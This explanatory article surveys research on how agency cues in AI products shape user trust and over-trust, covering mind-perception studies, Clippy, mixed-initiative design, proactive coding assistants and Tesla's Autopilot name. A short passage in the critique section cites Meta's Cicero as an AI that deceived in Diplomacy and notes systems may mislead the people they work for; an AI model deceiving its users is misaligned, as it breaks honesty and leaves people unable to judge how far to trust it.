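# Perceived agency in AI products: how the agency an interface signals affects user trust

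## What perceived agency, trust and over-trust mean

Perceived agency is the degree to which a user believes that a system can think, plan and act on its own. People form this belief about AI products such as chatbots, voice assistants and driver-assistance systems largely from features called agency cues. These include the product's name and voice, whether it writes "I", whether it offers help before anyone asks, and whether it acts first and reports afterwards. The belief affects trust, which in turn affects how much work people hand over and how carefully they check the results. Psychologists and human factors engineers, who study how people work with machines, were examining these judgments long before today's chatbots. The judgments matter more with AI agents, which can send email or change files as well as answer questions.

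### Agency, autonomy and control

Perceived agency is the degree to which a user thinks of a system as having intentions or plans. It differs from actual autonomy, which is what the system does without a person directing or approving it. Either can be high while the other is low. A phone menu with a warm voice and a first name may seem to a caller to have intentions, though a programmer wrote every branch in advance. A spam filter sorts thousands of messages without anyone approving them, but hardly anyone thinks of it as having a plan.

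Many writers also use "agency" to mean the user's own sense of being in charge. The World Economic Forum's *How to design for trust in the age of AI agents* (2026) uses it this way when it warns that people "need to feel they still have agency", meaning that users should understand when an AI is acting and how to step in. *Rise of Machine Agency* (Sundar, 2019) uses both senses and treats the tension between machine agency and human agency as a central problem for AI-driven media. "Autonomy" is ambiguous in the same way, so "user control" is a clearer name for the human side. The distinction matters in design. For example, an approval button gives the user more control and the system less actual autonomy, but it may leave perceived agency unchanged, because an assistant that asks "Shall I book it?" still sounds as if it has a plan.

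### Crediting a machine with a mind

Much of the vocabulary for perceived agency comes from a web survey reported in *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007), which collected 2,399 completed questionnaires from 2,040 people. In each questionnaire, the respondent compared 13 characters, including a baby, a frog, a family dog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot called Kismet, on one of 18 mental capacities. For example, the respondent might judge which character in each of the 78 possible pairs was more able to feel pain. The capacities fell into two groups whose ratings rose and fell together across the characters. Experience covered 11 capacities, including hunger, fear, pain, consciousness and joy. Agency covered seven: self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought. Respondents credited God with a great deal of agency and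 little experience. *On the Social-Relational Moral Standing of AI* summarises the result for robots as moderate agency and low experience, meaning that people were more willing to believe that a machine plans than that it feels.

The survey also linked agency to blame. Gray and colleagues asked which of two characters would deserve more punishment if both had caused a death. The answers correlated at 0.82 with perceived agency and at only 0.22 with perceived experience. Reluctance to harm a character showed the reverse pattern, correlating at 0.85 with experience and 0.26 with agency. So when things go wrong, users may also blame a product that seems to plan and decide.

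The two-part scheme is disputed. *Evidence of the unidimensional structure of mind perception* argues for a single dimension, which is understandable given that experience alone accounted for 88% of the variance in the ratings and agency for 8%. *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life* (2017), by a Stanford team, objects on other grounds that the two dimensions may describe how people tell dogs, robots and gods apart without describing how they divide up mental life itself. This second objection matters little for the study of products, because users are also telling one kind of thing from another when they judge an assistant. The single-dimension view would matter more because, if it is right, a cue that makes a chatbot seem to feel should also make it seem to plan.

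*Edible agents with perceptible minds*, a study of how people regard moving robots made of gelatin, cites two earlier experiments. In one, a human-like appearance raised ratings of experience (the capacity to feel). In the other, behaviour shifted ratings of agency. If the same pattern holds for software, an unprompted action should signal agency more strongly than a human-like face.

### Computers as social actors

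Mind attribution is a belief that people can report in a survey. In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and colleagues argued that people also apply social rules to computers automatically, even when they know that computers have no feelings. They distinguished this from anthropomorphism, the conscious attribution of human traits to something that is not human. Their claim is known as "computers are social actors", and much chatbot and robot design is based on it.

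The founding experiment, published in 1994, tested whether people are polite to computers. A desktop computer taught each participant 20 facts about American culture, gave a 12-question test, and then praised its own teaching. Participants then rated the computer's performance, either on the same machine or on an identical one in another room. People soften criticism when the person they are judging asks for their opinion, and the participants seemed to do the same for the computer. The average rating was 5.6 on the same machine and 4.5 on the other. The researchers had deliberately avoided human touches, so the program called itself "this computer" and never "I".

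Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, used the original scripts to repeat the experiment with 132 people. The ratings were 5.7 in both conditions. Heyselaar attributes the change to novelty, because a computer that commented on its own work was strange in the early 1990s and no longer is. There are other possible explanations, some of which Heyselaar raises. Participants may now assume that all computers share data over a network, in which case they might have been equally polite in both rooms. The replication also tested only politeness, one of several social habits that Nass's group studied. The original experiment had only ten people per condition, which is a small sample for a theory about people in general.

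A plain desktop program no longer draws this kind of politeness, but a system that talks fluently might. Experiments on chatbots that say "I" are better evidence on this than experiments on desktop programs. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs*, a study of how people talk to chatbots, assumes that people will respond to them socially because chatbots are new and give richer social cues than desktops did. We don't yet know whether those responses will outlast the novelty. If Heyselaar is right that novelty caused the effect, it should fade for chatbots too.

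### Judging from cues and judging from use

Novelty wears off because people gain experience, and Sundar's framework accounts for this by separating two ways users form a view of a machine. On the cue route, they judge it by what Sundar, in Penn State's *Using cues and actions to help people get along with artificial intelligence*, calls "superficial indicators of how the AI looks or what it apparently does", such as a human-like voice or a line on Netflix explaining why it recommends a film. On the action route, they judge it by working with it, as they give it instructions, see what it does and take back control.

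Cues trigger mental shortcuts, which can make people view a machine more or less favourably. Sundar's best-known example is the machine heuristic, in which people who learn that they are dealing with a machine apply their stereotypes of machines, including accuracy and precision but also coldness and rigidity. A pilot who relaxes because the autopilot has never failed shows automation bias, while someone who avoids all recommendations after one bad experience shows algorithm aversion. When a product offers no clear cues, Sundar adds, users rely on folk theories about algorithms, so leaving cues out does not make users neutral.

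The action route should correct the cue route over time, but this depends on users seeing the errors, which they often cannot do when an agent works out of sight.

### What trust consists of

Trust is a user's willingness to depend on a system when they would lose something if it failed. Letting a chatbot file a tax return requires trust, but asking it for a limerick doesn't, because the user risks nothing. This definition follows the most widely used one, by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), which describes trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party. In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See instead defined trust as an attitude, to distinguish it from the behaviour that follows from it. For them, trust is the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal under uncertainty.

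Trust usually consists of three judgments: whether the system is competent at the task (ability), whether it is honest and keeps to acceptable principles (integrity), and whether it has the user's interests in mind (benevolence). A shopping assistant might find the right products and quote accurate prices while steering buyers towards whatever earns its owner the highest commission. It would deserve a high rating for ability, a middling one for integrity and a low one for benevolence, and a single trust score would hide these differences.

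Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, measured trust in an AI assistant's ability, integrity and benevolence separately. They showed 270 American Reddit users a post about COVID-19 vaccines with an AI panel beside it. Some panels had one function, a summary, while others had three: topic tags, a summary and a fact-check. Half of the panels also gave a short reason for their output. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the assistant 5.40 for ability, 4.81 for integrity and 4.14 for benevolence. Of those shown three functions, 96% noticed that there was more than one, and the group rated the assistant as more versatile. Neither the number of functions nor the presence of a reason had any other effect that remained significant after correction for multiple tests, whether on perceived intelligence, anthropomorphism or any part of trust.

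Participants' impressions of the assistant did correlate with their trust in it. Those who found it more intelligent rated it higher on all three parts of trust, especially ability. Among participants who found it equally intelligent, those who found it more person-like rated it higher on benevolence but not on ability or integrity. These are correlations within one questionnaire, and users who already trusted the assistant may have rated everything generously. The assistant also took no actions, so the experiment is a weak test of agency in particular. Even so, the experiment is a reason not to assume that a cue changes trust just because users notice it.

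Users rely on a system when they follow its output or let it act. Lee and See distinguish this reliance from trust, which is an attitude, because other factors also affect whether people use a system. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Staff may also use a tool they doubt because their employer requires it. Questionnaires measure stated trust, which is at best a rough guide to reliance.

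Calibration is the match between trust and what the system can do on the task at hand. Over-trust is trust above that level, and under-trust (Lee and See say "distrust") is trust below it. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) had earlier named the matching behaviours: misuse is relying on automation where one should not, and disuse is rejecting automation that would have helped. Lee and See's example of misuse is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and it drifted off course for 24 hours without the crew stepping in. Their example of disuse is paper mills where some operators refused to work with automated controllers.

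A user's trust can also be well or poorly calibrated for each function of a system. Lee and See use "functional specificity" to mean how well a person's trust distinguishes one function from another. This distinction matters a great deal for a general-purpose assistant, which may be excellent at drafting a letter but poor at checking whether the recipient has changed jobs. A human-like persona gives the user a single name and voice to trust for all of these tasks.

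### What a wrong estimate costs

A small calculation with invented figures shows how over-trust does its damage. Suppose an AI agent takes over a routine task and nobody supervises it. Each success saves the user 10 minutes. Each error goes unnoticed at the time and costs 60 minutes to put right later. If *p* is the success rate, the average gain per task in minutes is

10*p* − 60(1 − *p*) = 70*p* − 60.

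The gain is zero when *p* is 60/70, or about 86%. Below that rate, handing over the task loses time.

A user who believes that the agent succeeds 95% of the time expects to save 6.5 minutes per task, and so delegates. If the true rate is 80%, the user loses 4 minutes per task. Over 20 tasks, the user loses 80 minutes instead of saving the expected 130. Under-trust also wastes time. A user who thinks a 95% agent succeeds only 80% of the time does the work by hand and misses out on saving 6.5 minutes per task. But a misjudgment doesn't always lead to the wrong choice. A user who believes that a 90% agent succeeds 99% of the time is poorly calibrated but still saves time by delegating.

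Users can also check the agent's work. Suppose a check takes 4 minutes and catches every error, and if it finds one, the user does the task by hand, as they would have without the agent. The gain is then 10*p* − 4 minutes.

| Success rate | Gain per task, unchecked | Gain per task, with a 4-minute check |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | −4.0 min | +4.0 min |
| 86% | +0.2 min | +4.6 min |
| 95% | +6.5 min | +5.5 min |

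Checking is the better policy until the success rate passes about 93%. A user who believes the rate is 95% therefore reasonably stops checking. If the true rate is 80%, that decision turns a gain of 4 minutes into a loss of 4. The loss comes from the user's wrong estimate, not from carelessness. Experience won't quickly correct the estimate, because the user doesn't notice errors when they happen and counts them as successes.

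Agency cues affect the calculation by changing the user's estimate of *p*. If a confident voice or unprompted actions raise that estimate but not the true rate, the user checks less and loses more.

### Why seeming more agentic can raise or lower trust

The management scholars Vanneste and Puranam, in *Artificial Intelligence, Trust, and Perceptions of Agency*, argue that agency cues can either raise or lower trust. Researchers who study trust between people assume that the trusted party can think, plan and act. Those who study technology don't make this assumption and, as the working-paper version notes, tend to speak of "confidence" instead. People see AI as more agentic than other technology but less agentic than a human. Vanneste and Puranam's plain-language account in INSEAD Knowledge, *Could More Human-Like AI Undermine Trust?*, suggests why AI seems more agentic than other technology.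 Systems that learn from data behave less predictably than systems that follow fixed rules, and users who cannot see how a machine reached its conclusion are more inclined to think it has a will of its own.

From there the theory has three steps. First, an AI that seems more agentic also seems more capable, as does its designer, and this raises trust. Second, users deciding whether to trust the AI focus more on the AI itself and less on the company that made it. Vanneste and Puranam write that "The more animated the puppet, the less noticeable its strings are." The third step is betrayal aversion, people's extra dislike of being let down by something that seems to choose, compared with plain bad luck. People are annoyed when an alarm clock fails, but when a friend promised to wake them and didn't, they are also hurt and may avoid depending on that friend again. The more an AI seems to choose,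 the more people expect its failure to feel like the friend's, which lowers their trust before any failure happens.

A simple formula, which is an illustration and no part of their article, shows how the steps combine. Let *A* be how trustworthy the AI seems, *D* how trustworthy its designer seems, *w* the weight the user gives to the AI as against the designer, and *B* the dread of betrayal. Then

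trust = *wA* + (1 − *w*)*D* − *B*.

A plain tool from a well-regarded company might have *A* = 5 and *D* = 8 out of ten, with *w* = 0.2 and *B* = 0, giving a trust score of 7.4. If the company then gives the tool a name, a voice and some initiative, the AI seems more capable, so *A* rises to 7. But the user also relies less on the company's reputation, which raises *w* to 0.7, and starts to worry about being let down, which raises *B* to 1. Trust falls to 6.3. At a company that people distrust, with *D* = 4, the same redesign raises trust from 4.2 to 5.1. Companies with poor reputations therefore have the most to gain from making their products seem like agents.

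Betrayal aversion also raises the success rate a user needs before delegating. If a user dreads an agent's error as though it wasted 90 minutes rather than 60, they need a 90% success rate instead of 86%. This user would turn down an agent that succeeds 88% of the time, even though it would save them an average of 1.6 minutes per task. They may have estimated the agent's ability accurately and still refuse, because they particularly dislike losing time to an agent's error.

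The evidence for betrayal aversion is decent. *Rage Against the Machine or Humans?* used the trust game, in which one player decides whether to depend on another who may not repay the favour, and found that participants trusted humans less than they trusted a machine. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for beliefs about how others would behave and for attitudes to unknown odds, and face-reading software detected more anger towards human partners. But the experiment compared humans with a machine, so it less directly supports Vanneste and Puranam's argument, which requires the same effect between two machines when one merely seems more agentic.

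Vanneste and Puranam's theory is also hard to disprove. *From AI to probabilistic automation*, a survey of 954 people, found that human-like product descriptions did not raise trust overall. That could mean that the opposing effects cancelled out or that there were no effects. A fair test would have to vary the designer's reputation, or how bad it is for users to be let down, and check whether trust changes in the direction the theory predicts. Such tests are possible, since Vanneste and Puranam propose how the context of use and the updating of trust over time should matter.

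### The published critique

Killoran, Park and Kietzmann (2024) presented *Delineation of Reasoning, Intentional Disclosure, and the Potential for Harm*, a comment in the same journal, as an extension of the theory. They raised concerns about AI systems' opacity, capacity for betrayal and potential to cause harm. Vanneste and Puranam replied in *Trust and Generative Artificial Intelligence*.

In discussing what leads people to see agency, the reply separates opacity from explainability. This distinction is useful because a large language model is opaque, in that nobody can follow its billions of internal calculations, yet it will produce a fluent explanation of any answer on request. If users see agency wherever they cannot see the workings, opacity should raise perceived agency. It is much less clear that the model's explanation would lower it, since people associate giving reasons with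 having a mind.

The reply discusses betrayal through the example of Cicero, an AI that Meta built to play the negotiation game Diplomacy and that has shown an ability to deceive. The theory requires only that users feel an AI could betray them, whether or not it can. If no AI could deceive, that fear would be a bias, and a designer might reasonably tone down agency cues to relieve it. But where a system can mislead the person it works for, as Cicero's behavior suggests is possible, some of the fear is a sensible response to a real risk, and relieving it would produce over-trust.

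A user may hesitate to trust an agent with access to their bank account because the possible loss is large, whatever the agent's apparent personality. If an experiment varied agency and stakes together, researchers could not distinguish this caution from betrayal aversion. In the INSEAD Knowledge account, Vanneste and Puranam propose adjusting perceived agency to reduce the fear of betrayal where undue scepticism keeps people from using a helpful system, and to lower trust where people already rely on a system too much, as researchers have documented in some medical uses.

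## Microsoft's Office Assistant and help that users did not ask for

In January 1997 Microsoft added an animated helper, the Office Assistant, to its Office programs. Users could choose among several characters, but the default was a cartoon paperclip named Clippit, which became widely known as Clippy. When someone typed an address followed by "Dear", the character appeared, said that they seemed to be writing a letter and offered to help. Many users hated it. Microsoft turned it off by default in Office XP in 2001 and removed it from Office 2007.

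The Assistant combined two strong agency cues by looking like a character and offering help unprompted. Much of the research behind it concerned when a program should offer unprompted help, but Microsoft left that part out of the product.

### What Lumière inferred

Eric Horvitz and others began the Lumière project at Microsoft Research in 1993 to build software that could work out what users were trying to do and whether they would welcome help. To see how hard this was, they first had human experts try it. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 2013), a 1998 paper that went online later, describes how volunteers worked through tasks in Excel while an expert in another room watched their screen and typed advice. The volunteers thought the advice came from an experimental help system.

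The experts could often identify a volunteer's goal, though sometimes only after some confusion, but they were usually unsure what help would be useful. Bad advice hindered the volunteers because they read the suggestions carefully and tried out the features mentioned, even irrelevant ones, although they knew the system was experimental. When an expert saw a volunteer using a suggested feature, the expert took this as proof of a correct guess and sent more of the same advice. With practice, the experts grew more cautious and began to write "if you are trying to do x, then...".

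The researchers built the experts' clues into a Bayesian network, a model that uses probabilities to link possible causes to observable signs. The clues included searching through several menus, undoing an action, closing a dialog box straight after opening it, and pausing after a burst of activity. No single clue is conclusive, since someone who pauses may be stuck or may be answering the phone. The network therefore combined the clues, adjusted for the user's expertise and gave less weight to older actions.

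From all this, the Excel prototype calculated how likely the user was to need help with each of about 40 problems. It also calculated the probability that the user would want help at that moment, and used only this second figure to decide whether to interrupt. If a user searched several menus, selected the whole spreadsheet and then paused, the probability might cross the threshold and a small window would appear. The user could keep working while the window was open, and if ignored it disappeared with the words "Sorry for the Bother". Users could set the threshold with a slider in the window that ran from "bother me less" to "bother me more", which Horvitz calls a "volume control" in *Lumiere Project*.

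### What Microsoft shipped

The Office Assistant covered far more user goals than the prototype, up to thousands in each program, but its models were shallower. According to Horvitz and colleagues, it kept no lasting profile of the user and did not estimate their skill. It considered only the last few actions, and ignored even those when the user typed a question. It also made no use of the probability that the user wanted help, and its Bayesian component provided help only when the user asked for it.

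According to Horvitz, the character appeared unprompted because the Office team had added a fairly simple set of rules that brought it forward with tips. When the researchers heard of this plan, they worried that it would distract people. Horvitz is not a neutral witness, since Microsoft had passed over his method, but his account explains how a product with serious research behind it could seem so obtuse. The behaviour that most strongly suggested a mind came from the simplest part of the program. A user who saw the character comment on their letter could reasonably assume that it had been following their work, but a rule had probably matched little more than an address and the word "Dear".

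Clifford Nass, whose experiments had found that people were polite to computers, thought that users judged Clippy as they would judge a person. Science Focus' *We all hated Clippy the Microsoft Office assistant* quotes him calling its behaviour "abysmal" and the character "utterly clueless" about how to treat people. A colleague who offered the same help every time you began a letter, however often you refused, would be insufferable, while a dialog box that did so would merely be badly designed. The software designer Alan Cooper argued that Microsoft had misunderstood Nass's research. In his view, people already responded socially to computers without faces, so adding a face only introduced an intruder.

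Clippy's history doesn't show how much the face mattered, because the character, the interruptions and the poor advice all arrived together. *Why People Hate the Paperclip*, a thesis by Swartz that combined several kinds of study, found that reactions to such helpers depended on how people labelled them, whether they appeared as characters and how they behaved, including whether they followed ordinary manners or told jokes. The face alone was therefore probably not to blame. Users could also dislike Clippy without distrusting it, since they might have thought it knew Excel perfectly well and still wanted it gone. People who switched it off also lost a convenient way to ask the help system questions, which was the part that drew on the research.

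### Shneiderman and Maes

In the year Office 97 came out, two researchers publicly debated whether software should take the initiative. Ben Shneiderman, of the University of Maryland, had coined the term "direct manipulation" for interfaces in which users point at what they want, see the result immediately and can undo it. Pattie Maes, of the MIT Media Lab, built software agents that learned a person's habits and acted on them without being asked. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from the debates.

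Shneiderman cared most about responsibility. He argued that people will take responsibility for the outcome when they can see their options and predict what each action will do. He also thought designers underrated human eyesight. In one demonstration he plotted the records of 4,700 young offenders by age and by the number of days officials took to decide on a treatment plan. The plot showed odd lines of dots, which his team first took for a bug. The dots represented young people from one county whom the authorities had brought in on the same day for possessing narcotics. Probably no one would have programmed an agent to look for that pattern. He objected still more strongly to human-like characters, which he thought deceived users and took away their sense of having done the work themselves.

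Maes argued that people delegate when they are overloaded. In her view, the web was too large and changeable to lay out on a screen, most new users had no training, and everyone had more to keep track of. She said that even if her car had a perfect interface for repairing the engine, she would still leave the job to someone else. Kasbah, one of her group's systems, let a student tell an agent to sell a second-hand CD within two months, starting at $12 and going no lower than $9. The student could then forget about it. Delegating meant giving up control over the details, which Maes was happy to do if the result was good enough.

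Maes and Shneiderman each conceded a good deal, which left neither with much reason to defend the Office Assistant. Maes said that an agent needs a well-designed ordinary interface beside it, that users must be able to understand and bypass it, and that the most successful agents so far were almost invisible. Shneiderman granted "half a point", accepting that software could adapt beneath the surface, as a car engine does, if what the user saw stayed predictable.

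Shneiderman and Maes still disagreed partly because they had different tasks in mind. Shneiderman worked with professionals and well-organised data, while Maes worked with occasional users and the web. Maes also deliberately chose tasks in which mistakes did little harm, such as suggesting a web page that turns out to be dull. Her case for delegation is persuasive for such tasks, but much weaker for an agent that can send email in the user's name. Even minor mistakes add up, though, and people hated Clippy even though each interruption took only a few seconds.

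### When to act, ask or stay silent

Two years later, Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* proposed a way to combine the two approaches. His example was LookOut, an add-on for Microsoft's Outlook email program. Each time the user opened a message, LookOut estimated from the text how likely they were to want to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked whether the user wanted help, or filled in an appointment for them to check.

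The choice depends on expected utility, the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability. Let *p* be the probability that the user has the goal the system guessed. Horvitz gives no numerical example, so the values here are invented, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| System's choice | User wants the help | User does not |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Stay silent | 0.4 | 1 |

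Asking is a little worse than acting when the user wants help, because they have to reply. When they don't, a question is a small nuisance, while an unwanted action is something to undo. Silence still has some value to a user who wants help, since they can do the task by hand or call up the system themselves. The expected utilities are:

- act: *p*
- ask: 0.8*p* + 0.7(1 − *p*) = 0.7 + 0.1*p*
- stay silent: 0.4*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 − 0.6*p*

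Silence and asking are equally good when 1 − 0.6*p* = 0.7 + 0.1*p*, which gives *p* = 3/7, or about 0.43. Asking and acting are equally good when 0.7 + 0.1*p* = *p*, which gives *p* = 7/9, or about 0.78. The system should therefore stay silent below 0.43, ask between 0.43 and 0.78, and act above 0.78. At *p* = 0.6, asking has a value of 0.76, silence 0.64 and acting 0.60. If the system could not ask, it should act once *p* passed 0.625, and it would take many more unwanted actions.

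If one in five people who type "Dear" want help with a letter, this calculation gives silence a value of 0.88 and asking a value of 0.72. Clippy's offer would then leave users worse off on average, even though it only asks. For someone who has already refused several times, *p* is lower still, but a program can take that into account only if it keeps some record of the user.

The values also change with the situation. Horvitz notes that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on other work, and the same is surely true of an unwanted question. If the value of an unwanted question drops from 0.7 to 0.5, the system should do nothing until *p* reaches about 0.56. Agency cues may matter too. If Nass was right that people resent an interruption more when it comes from a character, a product with a face should interrupt less often than a plain one.

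LookOut could run with an animated character that spoke aloud, which Horvitz wanted to behave like a "courteous butler". It waited longer before offering help with long messages, because people took longer to read them, and it apologised and left if the user ignored it. Users could set the two thresholds themselves.

The method depends on how accurately the system estimates *p*. If the system puts *p* at 0.8 when the true figure is 0.4, it will act, even though the expected value of acting is 0.4 and that of staying silent is 0.76. The system is also estimating whether the user has a goal at all, which is different from asking permission to carry out something the user has already requested.

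### Programming with an assistant that steps in

Large language models can write much better help than the Office Assistant could, but someone still has to decide when to offer it. In *Assistance or Disruption?*, Pu, Xia and colleagues (2025) had 18 computer science students write three small Python programs, each with a different version of an assistant built on a 2023 GPT-4 model. One version responded only to requests. Another also stepped in unasked, by sending messages or editing the code. The third did this too, and it also showed what it was doing through a moving cursor and a status bubble, and attached conversations to the relevant lines of code.

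The students felt the assistant was more like a partner when it stepped in without being asked. On a seven-point scale from partner (low) to tool (high), the request-only version scored 5.67, the version that stepped in without showing its activity scored 4.17, and the version with the cursor scored 3.61. All three versions gave the model the same instructions, so stepping in was enough to make the assistant seem more like a partner, without a new persona or a face.

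The proactive assistant was also disruptive. Students rated disruption at 1.56 for the request-only version, 4.61 for the proactive version without the cursor and 3.78 for the proactive version with it. Pu and colleagues conclude that showing the assistant's activity reduced disruption, but the difference between the two proactive versions was not statistically significant, and four students found the display distracting.

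The students did not finish tasks significantly faster with the proactive versions, although they were enthusiastic about them and several said they felt more efficient. The average task took just under 17 minutes. The students did spend less time interpreting each response from the proactive versions, about 19 seconds compared with 34.5 seconds for the request-only version.

Whether students welcomed an interruption depended heavily on what triggered it. Of 398 unprompted interventions, they took up 212 (53%), ignored or missed 138 and found 48 (12%) disruptive. They responded most often when the assistant interrupted after they had pasted or changed several lines (73%), written a comment in the code (69%) or run the program (67%). But comments also caused false alarms, because some students wrote them as notes to themselves. The most frequent trigger, finishing a block of code, produced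 so many empty acknowledgements that students ignored about half of them.

Inactivity was a poor sign that a student needed help. The assistant treated 30 seconds without activity as a sign that the student might be stuck, much as Lumière had counted a pause as evidence that a user wanted help. But the students said they were usually thinking at such moments and would rather ask for help once they had failed. Disruptions were also most common (18) while students were writing code they had already planned. Only four occurred during debugging, although debugging made up more than a quarter of all interactions. A student who has just run a program is already waiting for a result, so help is likely to be welcome and an interruption does little harm.

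These were short exercises with nothing at stake, and the model was far weaker than current ones. A better model would probably make more of the interventions useful, but it would not necessarily detect when someone was thinking.

### Timing help by sensing strain

Liu, Karoui and colleagues (2026), in *Sensing What Surveys Miss*, used physical signals to estimate when people needed help. Their 32 participants answered multiple-choice general-knowledge questions while electrodes on two fingers measured skin conductance, which rises with mental strain. Software also tracked hesitant mouse movements. When the estimated strain crossed a threshold, a box offered help. Anyone who accepted could select part of the question and receive an explanation from a small language model.

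The threshold changed after every question. It dropped sharply if someone had answered wrongly without being offered help, so that the next offer would come sooner, and rose sharply if they had declined help and answered correctly. For comparison, each participant also used a version that adjusted the threshold in the opposite direction and one that adjusted it at random.

Participants got 62% of the questions right with the properly adjusted version, 55% with the random one and 51% with the backward one. They accepted 68% of the adjusted version's offers, compared with 44% for the random version and 39% for the backward one. They also rated the adjusted version more benevolent, at 3.75 on a five-point scale, compared with about 3.4 and 3.1. The same model gave the explanations in all three versions, so users' trust seems to depend partly on when help arrives, as well as on how good it is.

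Liu and colleagues emphasise a rise in accuracy from 41% to 62%, but the 41% comes from a calibration round that everyone completed first. The seven-point gain over random timing is a fairer measure. Even that gain may partly reflect the amount of help, since participants accepted about ten explanations in 20 questions with the properly adjusted version and about seven with the random one. All three versions used the same sensors, so the experiment doesn't show that skin conductance works better than simpler clues. The adjustments also relied on knowing the right answers, which an assistant in an ordinary office would not have.

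Thirty of the 32 participants said that the offers did not disrupt them, a much more favorable response than the programmers gave. A quiz has a natural break after every question and requires less sustained thought than programming.

### When users wait for help

The best argument for systems that offer help unprompted is that people rarely ask for it. Liu and colleagues cite earlier survey research in which often fewer than 10% of respondents used optional explanations. In their own study, 22 participants liked it when the system took the initiative, and only three wanted more control over it.

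But in less than an hour, several participants began to wait for the AI's help. One "kept waiting for it" in a block where the help sometimes failed to appear, and another was frustrated for the same reason. A third found a block with little help stressful but relaxed in the next, knowing that the AI would help anyway. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a subtle shift of agency from the user to the system. They did not test how well people managed alone afterwards, so the study does not show whether the habit would last.

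Half of the programmers similarly came to rely on the assistant to write the code while they reviewed it. One noticed paying less attention to what it wrote, and another felt less ownership of the code the more the assistant did without being asked. Some worried that they no longer understood their own programs. Others didn't mind, and one pointed out that code in industry has many authors. One student regained control by giving the assistant small steps and checking each one. Pu and colleagues relied on students' own accounts of their understanding and did not test it, so the study does not show how many mistakes a less attentive reviewer would miss.

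Horvitz's method treats each decision separately, but each offer of help affects how the user behaves next time. Suppose that someone has grown so used to help that they stop trying when none comes. The value to them of the system staying silent when they want help then falls from 0.4 to 0.2, and the probability of wanting help at which the system should ask falls from 0.43 to 0.33. The system therefore offers help more often, which gives the user more reason to wait for it.

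A designer who wants people to keep thinking for themselves has to account for that when setting the values. If a user could solve the problem with another minute's thought, the designer might value silence at 0.6 even when the user would like help, and the system would stay silent until *p* reached 0.6. Liu and colleagues suggest a gentler compromise, in which the system starts with a hint and gives fuller help only if the user keeps struggling.

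## Tesla's Autopilot: a name that suggested more than the car could do

In October 2015 Tesla sent its cars a software update with a feature it called Autopilot, which let them follow a marked lane and keep their distance from the vehicle ahead. Drivers could travel for miles without turning the wheel, but Tesla required them to keep their hands on it, watch the road and be ready to take over at once. Autopilot could run for weeks without anything prompting drivers to pay attention, which was more dangerous than Clippy's annoying interruptions.

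### What the car did and what the driver still had to do

Engineers grade driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. Level 0 features only give warnings, for example when a car drifts out of its lane. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises. A car can do without a human driver only at Levels 4 and 5, and at Level 4 only under set conditions. Autopilot is at Level 2 because it needs constant supervision, as Insurance Journal's *Tesla to Fight California's Claim It Overhypes Autopilot* (2025) explains. Full Self-Driving, the more ambitious package Tesla sold alongside it, also needs constant supervision.

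It is hard to judge a Level 2 car's abilities from how it drives. The car makes hundreds of small steering corrections that nobody directs or approves, so its autonomy from one second to the next is high. But it may not detect a situation it can't handle, so the driver has to notice instead.

The name is an agency cue because a pilot is the person in charge of a craft, and "auto" gives that job to the machine. "Traffic Jam Assist", Audi's name for a Level 2 system, implies that a person is driving and the system is helping. Tesla has long replied that an aircraft's autopilot needs a pilot too, according to Electrek's *FSD false advertising case*. That is true, but only drivers who know this would take the name as a warning. Airline pilots also train for when the autopilot hands back control, and at cruising altitude they usually have more time to react than a driver approaching a junction.

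### What drivers inferred from five names

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, tested how much people read into the name alone. Its interviewers telephoned a nationally representative sample of 2,005 drivers in late 2018, and IIHS published the results in June 2019. *What's in a name?* (2020), the journal version, reports that the interviewers asked each driver about two names chosen at random from five. All five belonged to Level 2 systems then on sale. The interviewers withheld the brands and gave no other information about the systems, according to AASHTO Journal's *IIHS Studies Find Motorists Get 'Confused' by Vehicle Automation Technology*.

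The table uses figures from IIHS's *Driving automation research program* (2022) and shows how many drivers thought each behaviour was safe while the system was on. The other names were Traffic Jam Assist, Super Cruise, Driving Assistant Plus and ProPilot Assist.

| Behaviour | Autopilot | Range for the other four names |
|---|---|---|
| Talking with a passenger | 68% | 60–65% |
| Adjusting the stereo | 58% | 50–55% |
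| Keeping a foot away from the pedals | 37% | 25–37% |
| Taking hands off the wheel | 48% | 21–33% |

About 800 people answered for each name, so a gap between two names has to be roughly five percentage points to stand out from sampling error. The 15-point gap between Autopilot and ProPilot Assist on taking hands off the wheel is far larger than that. The three-point gap between Autopilot and Driving Assistant Plus on talking to a passenger is too small to stand out, and talking to a passenger is normal in any car. The name made the most difference for behaviours where a wrong belief could do the most harm. Six per cent of drivers thought they could safely nap with Autopilot on, compared with 3 per cent for the other names.

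Cadillac's Super Cruise was the only one of the five systems that allowed hands-free driving. It used a camera to check that the driver was watching the road, while the other four warned drivers who took their hands off the wheel, according to IIHS's account of the survey. Yet fewer than a third of drivers thought hands-free driving was safe with Super Cruise, so their beliefs about the names did not rank the systems correctly.

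A serious weakness of the survey is that Autopilot had been in the news for three years by then, so many people must have recognised it without hearing the word "Tesla". Some of them may have been thinking of Elon Musk's predictions, or of videos of drivers with their hands in their laps. An invented name with the same meaning would have separated the effect of the wording from that of Autopilot's fame. The survey also measured the beliefs of the general public, most of whom had probably never driven a Tesla.

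Tesla had already commissioned a survey of 675 German owners in 2016, when German regulators were pressing it to change the name, to show that the name hadn't misled them. Fortune (2016) reports that 98% understood what Autopilot did and where its limits lay. The survey company's slides, *Awareness and utilization of the Autopilot* (Weßner, 2016), show that the online interview took about three minutes. An owner who has seen the car's warnings can easily answer a short question about them correctly. The survey is decent evidence that owners knew the system's limits, but it doesn't show that they drove within them.

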